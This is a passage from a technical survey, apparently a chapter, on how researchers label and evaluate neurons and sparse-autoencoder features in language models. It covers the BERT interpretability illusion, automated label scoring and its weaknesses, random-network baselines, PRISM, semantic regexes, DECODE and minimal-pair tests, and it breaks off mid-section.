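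### One BERT neuron with three plausible labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested labelling by inspection on BERT, an earlier language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in the final layer's activation at a special marker token, and treated each number as a neuron. Their four datasets contained 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages used for question answering, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

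On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector of questions about what songs mean, because its strongest examples were about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its strongest examples described historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described characters taking out objects, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. The model was the same for all three datasets, but a researcher with only one of them would have had good reason to trust a label that the other two contradict.

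To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators read sets of ten sentences, which were either the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were strongest examples or random ones. Two annotators read each set and noted any property that several sentences shared, even one as simple as length. The annotators covered 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences.

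| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns were mostly real, in that annotators found far fewer in random sentences. But neurons did no better than random directions. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because it includes cases where both annotators found a pattern but not the same one.

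### Why random directions produce patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters, and different datasets occupy different regions of the space. To see why this is enough, suppose each activation is just two numbers. The Quora data has song questions at (5, 1) and maths questions at (1, 5), while Wikipedia has sentences with dates at (5, −6) and sentences about animals at (2, −3). Along the direction (1, 0), the songs have the highest projection in Quora and the dates have the highest in Wikipedia. Along an arbitrary direction, (0.6, 0.8), the maths questions project to 4.6 and the songs to 3.8, so the top Quora examples are all about maths. The animals project to −1.2 and the dates to −1.8, so the top Wikipedia examples are all about animals. Each direction gives a clean pattern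 in each dataset because some cluster has to be farthest along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

The evidence fits this account, though some of it is weak. A simple classifier could distinguish most of the datasets using the activations alone. To test the role of clusters, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's strongest examples were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 when they had not. Both overlaps are small, and the difference between them was statistically significant in only two of the four datasets.

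Unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top ten. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions farthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric filled 56 of them. But removing these outliers did not remove the illusion. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who reported anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron and token pairs, the count rose or fell steadily through the groups in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single dataset 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never. The tokens with the most such trends included quotation marks, "can" and "is".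 Reading the ten sentences with the most extreme activations would not have revealed these trends, because nearly any ten sentences share a few common words, and usually a more noticeable topic.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity, meaning that neuron 221 might respond to several properties, with each dataset revealing one of them. The three labels would then be incomplete rather than spurious. The success of random directions doesn't rule this out. If the model stores many features in superposition, a random direction overlaps slightly with many of them, and its strongest examples will show whichever one dominates in the data. Whether the labels are incomplete or spurious, a label based on one dataset doesn't reliably predict what the neuron will respond to in another.

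Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already found something similar in networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they collected the images that most activated single units and those that most activated random directions. The images for one unit shared a round stroke at the lower end of the digit, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They judged the two kinds of set equally coherent and concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole rather than to individual units. They judged by eye, without blind annotators or a count, so the BERT study is stronger evidence.

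### Whether sparse autoencoders escape the problem

An SAE feature's strongest examples can suggest a clear meaning even when its direction is close to random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Language models wrote labels from the top examples and then used them to predict which other passages would activate the features. These predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted SAEs and 90% for the ordinary ones. The restricted SAEs' top examples also looked coherent to a human reader, with themes such as future deadlines or kindness.

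This comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. The restricted directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36% of their squared length could still point elsewhere. More importantly, the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could learn freely in these SAEs. The version closest to the BERT experiment fixed the encoder at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features still had labels that predicted activations more than 70% of the time. So a random encoder can yield some features that look interpretable, but apparently far fewer than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

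A more varied dataset should also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied may avoid the BERT illusion because their examples came from the Pile, a mixture of many text sources, and because each neuron promoted one specific next token. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) checked SAE features on a second corpus. Many were less active there, but the active ones were about as interpretable as before. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that one label fits both corpora, since neuron 221 was also interpretable on each dataset.

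The choice of examples can matter even within one corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the labels of SAE features on different random draws of text. On three of four measures, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Scores also shifted between corpora. Some of that may be legitimate, since a feature for legal language should do badly on computer code, but scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text.

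### Below the top of the range

A feature's top twenty examples may be a tiny and unusual part of its activity. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and its label fits the 500 strongest and a tenth of the others. The label will fit all of the top twenty, but only 1,450 tokens overall, or 14.5%.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked at the whole range. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They then picked four features with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, they drew roughly 1,000 activations of all strengths, and a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the label fitted the text:

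- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token.
- 2: it is loosely related to the active text, or related to what stands near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text.

The labels fitted the strongest activations very well, but the ratings fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate feature responded almost entirely to the bridge at high activations, but also to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks at lower ones. The transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The Arabic script feature had shown the same decline.

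Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, with different consequences for the label. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, in which case "Golden Gate Bridge" would be right and weak activations would mean the model is less sure the bridge is present. The feature might cover a broader idea of which the bridge is the best example, so the label would be too narrow. Or weak activations might come from interference between overlapping directions or a fault in the SAE, in which case no label should cover them. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

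How much weak activations matter is also disputed. Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about them, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted online, objects that naming features after their strongest examples creates a false sense of security, since most of the time that the Golden Gate feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One commenter on the post applies this to circuits. Suppose a later feature adds the Golden Gate feature to one for positive sentiment. A label that holds only for strong activations explains the sum when the text mentions the bridge, but not when a weak Golden Gate activation combines with weak sentiment. Another suggestion in the comments is to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. That would make the labels more accurate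 but leave much of the feature's activity unexplained.

Even a feature's strongest activations can mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports features that reach their listed maximum only on the marker token that opens every text. One of them, labelled "monetary values and financial information", has an activation of 156 on that token. Sorting by activation would put the marker first, although it has nothing to do with money. The paper also reports labelled features that were active on more than 90% of all tokens, so a handful of top examples can reveal very little about them.

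*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined a feature with the working label "AI self-disclaimer". Its strongest passages typically opened with a phrase like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". Repeating the labelling blind on the same passages produced two further labels. Steering with the feature at many strengths also produced changes that the original label did not predict. The study concludes that the label described only the range of activation typical of the data.

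### One label on 101 features

A label can fit a feature at every activation strength and in every dataset and still fail to distinguish it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. Several features share one description, which is the reverse of polysemanticity.

McCann reanalysed labels that Marks and colleagues had written by hand for features in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70m. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features from 18 layers and four kinds of component. This label omits differences between the features. According to notes beside some of the labels, one feature responded in algebra, another in scientific text, and others predicted "are" or "were".

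McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of eight equally likely features takes three such questions, so it takes three bits. If four of the eight are labelled "plural nouns" and the others have labels of their own, the label identifies the feature completely half the time. The other half of the time, four candidates remain, which would take two more questions. On average one bit is missing, so the labels supply two of the three bits. In general, for $N$ features of which $n_a$ have label $a$, the labels supply

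$$\log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). After reading a label, then, one is on average about as uncertain as if seven equally likely features remained.

Scoring a label by how well it predicts one feature's activity can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" could predict all 101 features well. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which works as follows:

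1. For a feature $f$, find the $k$ other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts.
2. For each such neighbour $g$, pick a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Show a language model the label of $f$ and ask how likely $f$ is to be active on each text. Call its estimates $J(t^+)$ and $J(t^-)$.
4. Repeat with more pairs and calculate how often the model gives $t^+$ the higher estimate:

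$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big).$$

A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5, and one that always distinguishes them would score 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, scoring a feature would take roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction score. McCann defines the score but has not yet run it. It cannot compare two features that are active on exactly the same texts, because they provide no pairs. McCann also suggests a correction that needs less computation, dividing a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, because if ten layers each had a perfect "Arabic script" feature, every one of those labels would lose nine-tenths of its score.

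The figures come from a single, unusual collection. All fifteen of its most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so many features were described with a small vocabulary. A more varied sample would probably have fewer collisions. Pooling two models and many layers also raises the count, because a label like "plural nouns" isn't meant to identify a feature's layer. Adding the layer number would recover some of the missing bits. But McCann counts only identical wording as a collision, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels. The stated 470 Gemma and 277 Pythia entries, less one duplicate, would also make 746 features rather than 722. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but has not measured this.

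Some collisions may describe the model correctly, since it could usefully represent plural nouns at several layers. Others may come from the SAE. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line. For example, each might respond to its own haphazard selection of mathematical terms. Both would look like clean maths features when read alone, and the fault would appear only when their examples were compared. A more specific label wouldn't help, because there is no meaningful difference between the two features to describe. Kim and colleagues built a visual tool for such comparisons and tried it with three experts on a dictionary of 16,384 features.

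### Where inspection has worked

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, because it can reinforce what a researcher already believes. Researchers can also easily pick flattering examples, even unintentionally. Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential for deciding what to test, but ask researchers to turn it into a specific claim that could prove false. They also recommend comparing examples with a baseline and showing where those examples lie in the overall distribution. The BERT study used random sentences as a baseline, and the ratings across activation strengths showed where the strongest examples of Claude's features lay in the distribution.

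Labels found by inspection have held up best when they were narrow and easy to check. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contained features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters). Like the Arabic feature, the Hebrew one promoted tokens in its own script. The labellers could not have learned this from the top examples alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that scepticism about interpretable neurons led several researchers to study a few of them in great detail, hoping to establish at least some clear cases.

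A reader can also inspect examples to compare two kinds of unit, since the same reader's habits affect both. Templeton and colleagues read examples for 50 random SAE features and 50 random neurons. They found the neurons much harder to interpret because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

Templeton and colleagues combined inspection and testing to interpret a feature that responds to errors in code. The feature was active on a Python program that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", which fit at least three labels: Python errors, typos, or mistakes in code generally. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which ruled out a Python-only label. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. And it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing was misspelled. They interpreted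 it as representing a broad variety of errors in code. They suspect that many other features represent different kinds of code error. If so, the label is accurate but not specific to this feature.

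## Can language models write and grade the labels?

Some SAEs have tens of millions of features, far too many for people to label by reading examples. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability, in which one language model (the explainer) writes the labels and another (the scorer) grades them. This is fast, and researchers can use the scores to find labels that have nothing to do with their features. But a label can score well even if the feature is inactive on most of the texts that fit the label. Labels for SAEs trained on a network with random weights can also score about as well as labels for SAEs trained on a real language model.

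### From examples to a score

A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. Collect passages on which the feature is active, as in labelling by inspection. Many pipelines take the strongest, and some sample the whole range.
2. Give the explainer these passages with the activations marked, and ask for a label.
3. Pick other passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't.
4. Give the scorer the label and the new passages without their activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
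5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared two common prompts for generating labels. One lists every token of the five most strongly activating passages next to its activation and asks the explainer model to complete a sentence about the main thing the neuron detects. The other shows the twenty most strongly activating passages as ordinary text, with markers around the active tokens.

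There are three common ways to score a label. In simulation, which a team at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the true activations $a_t$, taken over all tokens in all the passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

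Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The correlation is $10/(\sqrt{12}\times\sqrt{25})$, or about 0.58. It is below 1 because the label wrongly covers the third token. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation, so simulation tests whether a label predicts where a feature is more active, but not how active it is.

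Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two cheaper tasks. In detection, the scorer says whether each passage contains anything that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often grade both by balanced accuracy:

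$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{inactive})\big).$$

Guessing scores 0.5, and so does always answering "yes". Some studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a random active example gets a higher rating than a random inactive one. Guessing also scores 0.5 on this measure.

### High scores for labels that are too broad

Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive texts equal weight, even if active ones are very rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1 text in 1,000, and its label fits 90% of the active texts and 5% of the inactive ones. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925, which looks excellent. But among 100,000 texts, the label fits 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The share of fitting texts that activate the feature is

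$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

Whether this matters depends on how we use the label. If we know the feature is active and use the label to guess what the text contains, we will be right 90% of the time. If we use the label to predict which texts will activate the feature, more than 98% of the texts we pick will not activate it. For half of our picks to be right, the label could fit only about 0.09% of inactive texts. Such a label would be far more precise, but its balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.925 to 0.95.

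*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar weakness in simulation scores. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five would all contain "2000", so only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so this half-wrong label would almost always get a perfect score.

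Huang and colleagues then tested real labels. GPT-4 had labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. About 1,700 of those labels scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on every string that fits the label and on no others. They had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases to fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label.

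For the best-scoring labels in the collection, on average only 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Still, the F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56 for the real labels, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons.

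Within this group, a higher GPT-4 score did not predict a better result (correlation −0.1). All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, so the score may still be useful across all neurons. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. Some of the errors may be weak activations, which are hard to cover with a label based on the strongest examples.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons to represent the labelled concepts. For example, if a neuron's label mentioned years, they could patch its activation from a prompt about a different year into "The year after 2023 is" and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. A single neuron may be too small a unit to represent a concept. A probe that used 16 neurons with similar labels could tell whether a string fitted the label with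 an F1 score of 0.73, but a probe that used 16 random neurons did nearly as well, with a score of 0.69, so information about the concept seems to be spread across much of the layer.

### Good scores from random networks

Researchers also use these scores to judge whether an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this use on networks that had learned little or nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model and three versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token, even when the same token recurred. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded labels for 100 features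 from each SAE.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The two versions' scores differed more in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that scores separated trained from random networks for a one-layer transformer.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network, "Thursday" always enters as the same vector, and multiplying it by the same random weights always gives the same result. An SAE can find a direction for that result, and "the word Thursday" is then a correct label. Heap and colleagues also show that if an input is a sum of a few features from a large set, multiplying it by any matrix gives another sum of the same kind. The structure that an SAE is trained to find can therefore come from the text and remain after the random weights are applied.

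So the labels for a random network may well be accurate, but the score can't show whether training had anything to do with the features. To look for a difference between trained and random networks, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, they spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Entropy therefore revealed a difference that the label scores did not, though it is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature for eight synonyms and one for eight unrelated words would get the same value.

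Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. Their restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones in label scores and on other standard tests. They scored 0.69, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, when a probe had to find a concept using a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited features to change one fact and leave others alone.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most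 common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%.

This experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the units that produced them, though it did not involve labels. The test may be harder than the real problem in one respect, because random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands that language models have.

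### How much scores depend on the setup

Even if a score measured the right thing, researchers would need it to stay the same when they repeat the measurement. van der Ben and colleagues, who found that the top ten features changed almost completely from one draw of text to another, also measured which parts of the pipeline cause the most trouble. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

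$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}} .$$

The result is near 1 if each feature keeps its own score when the setup changes. It is near 0 if one feature's score varies as much as the scores of different features do, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. Values under 0.5 usually count as poor. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for a larger model, Apertus-8B:

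| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable measure, but its scores still varied greatly depending on which examples were drawn. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Its low values in the last row are especially worrying because paraphrasing a label shouldn't change how well it describes a feature. Labels from different setups remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed widely, so comparing only the labels would not have revealed these problems.

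Averages over many features were steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Researchers usually compare these averages when they claim that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another, but the differences between SAE types were small and inconsistent. Two types differed moderately in their simulation scores on Pythia and not at all in their fuzzing scores. The type of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the random draw accounted for 59%.

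van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating every evaluation with several draws and reporting how much the scores change. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere.

### Scoring well without the label

Repeating an evaluation can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a flaw in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The software that prepared the passages marked tokens in two different ways:

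- In passages that activate the feature, it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
- In passages that don't, it marked a fixed number of tokens. This number was the average count of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up.

The average in the second rule includes weakly active tokens, which the first rule leaves unmarked. As a result, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" unless the number of marks equals the fixed number for inactive passages. Over 1,001 stored evaluations of 500 features in GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

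Chen gave the rule an advantage by supplying the fixed number. A version that used only the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, still higher than the language models' 0.844. On a small set of evaluations of a Gemma model, it was unclear whether this version beat the language models. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks, because the website had stored only the scorers' answers.

Simulation can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those that activate the feature, the activation peaks at the middle token. On one set of features, always predicting a peak at the middle token gave a correlation of 0.72 with the true activations, compared with 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B's predictions from the labels.

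Chen found no sign that the language models counted marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the number of marks no longer indicated the answer, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Still, a balanced accuracy of 0.838 is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because one could score higher on the same passages without the label.

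Chen also does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Chen ranked 49 features by their simulation scores on the stored passages and again on new passages cut at random positions, and the two rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.73). This evidence is limited because the test might not detect a distorted ranking. When Chen deliberately added a position cue to half the features, the test did not detect it in any of the 200 trials.

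Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if, on the same passages, it beats every rule that ignores the label and loses this advantage when the scorer gets a different feature's label. Some scorers can meet this standard. On the new passages, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the rule that always picks the middle token scored 0.003.

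### Several labels, or stricter ones

Better scoring won't help if a single phrase can't describe the feature. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) therefore give each feature five labels. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then writes a label for each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. If a feature has only one meaning, its five labels should be similar. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had listed as possibly having a single meaning, received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among others.

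Kopf and colleagues tested each label by generating new text that fitted it and checking whether this text activated the feature more than ordinary text did. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels from their method, PRISM, had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the older single labels. Choosing the best of five raises the score in itself, since the best of five labels taken from other neurons still averaged 0.65. The gain over that baseline is smaller but still substantial. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as a single label, so PRISM usually finds one description that fits well and several that fit less well.

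PRISM did much worse on SAE features. Its best labels averaged 0.57 on GPT-2 small and 0.54 on Gemma, where labels that also used the feature's effects on the model's output scored 0.58. One possible reason is that PRISM picks passages by their average activation over up to 512 tokens, which could miss features that are active on only one or two tokens.

Boggust and colleagues changed the language of the labels instead. Their semantic regexes are patterns built from a few standard parts:

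- `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches words for colours, such as "red" and "blue".

Users can put parts in sequence, allow alternatives or restrict a pattern to one kind of context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that activates on a politician's last name after a title.

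These patterns scored about as well as ordinary labels on features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for labels from the two ordinary prompts. When Boggust and colleagues relabelled the same feature from different samples of passages, they got an identical pattern 33.6% of the time. The ordinary prompts gave identical labels 12.2% and 0% of the time. Consistency makes duplicate features easier to spot, but a smaller vocabulary could also make different features more likely to share a label.

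Boggust and colleagues also tested the patterns on 24 AI experts. Each expert read a label, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature, and wrote one similar phrase that should not. The experts separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with patterns as with ordinary labels on 9 of the 12 features. Extra words in the ordinary labels sometimes misled them. One feature was active on forms of "expected to", but its label added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one expert wrongly thought merely mentioning the phrase wouldn't activate it. Patterns could also be too brief. The pattern `[:field musician:]` described a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but it would fit "guitarist" too.

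Another approach is to let the explainer test and revise its label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures the activations, and revises the label up to four times. One of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The agent also revised its labels to do better on the same measures used to rank them. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, a label that mentioned only technology and troubleshooting became "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts".

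### Agreement among explainers, checked by people

All of these methods still rely on language models to judge the result. DECODE, a visual tool Kim and colleagues built for comparing features, brings people back into the process. Three language models label each feature independently, and the tool groups the phrases they agree on. It also shows passages from across the feature's activation range and each label's detection, fuzzing and text-similarity scores. Agreement is some evidence that a label is right, but the three models may share biases.

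An expert uses this information to decide whether a feature is well explained and, if not, what went wrong. The labels may omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or omit the context. The feature itself may have no coherent pattern, or it may split a concept arbitrarily with another feature. Experts can't inspect thousands of features, so a simple classifier trained on their decisions predicts the rest.

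Three experts each spent about two hours on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B and made final decisions by hand on 85 to 106 features. With a classifier's help, they rated 45 to 51% of the dictionary as well explained and 43 to 46% as having no coherent pattern. If these ratings are right, most of the failures come from the sparse autoencoder, and better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem.

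To check these decisions, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand, and the researcher decided the final answers. These answers are a careful second opinion rather than an independent ground truth. Kim and colleagues compared results by macro-F1, which gives each of the five categories equal weight. Fixed rules based mainly on the automatic scores reached 0.36, individual experts with their classifiers reached 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts combined reached 0.62.

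The combined result doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because the comparison included only features that at least one expert had reviewed by hand. The classifier made the decisions for nearly all the others, and its own decisions on the reviewed features scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

Human review was most clearly useful for finding features with no coherent pattern. The experts and their classifiers identified 67 to 87% of these features. The automatic rules identified only 10% of them and rated 58% as well explained.

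Seeing the models' labels can also bias an expert. One expert read the labels before the passages and found that the models agreed on "missing" for one feature. The expert looked for that idea, saw few matches and rejected the labels, but reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other decisions this way. The other two experts read the passages first and did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that future tools require experts to read the passages before the labels.

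## How can varying the input test what a feature responds to?

Passages from a dataset are weak evidence for a label when several properties of the text usually occur together. If most of the French passages are about Paris, a feature for French and a feature for Paris will have similar top examples and detection scores. Researchers can separate the two by writing texts in which only one property changes. Such tests can quickly show that a label is wrong, but confirming a label is harder because the texts may also differ in ways that nobody thought of.

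### Changing one property and keeping the rest

The simplest test uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one property. "The key was lost" and "The keys were lost" differ in number, so a feature labelled "plural nouns" should be active only on the second.

Which edits make a fair test depends on the feature's label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking that contrast when the words change, while a feature for a particular word can stop responding when a synonym replaces that word. Paraphrases are therefore a good test of labels that name a meaning. Texts that keep the wording but change the meaning also test these labels. For example, a feature labelled "injuries to people" should be active on "The dog bit the man" but not on "The man bit the dog".

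With two candidate properties, the best design uses every combination of them. Suppose a feature has the label "French text", and its mean activations (invented for this example) are as follows:

| | About Paris | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 8 | 1 |
| English text | 7 | 0 |

The effect of the topic is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the language is the average difference between the rows:

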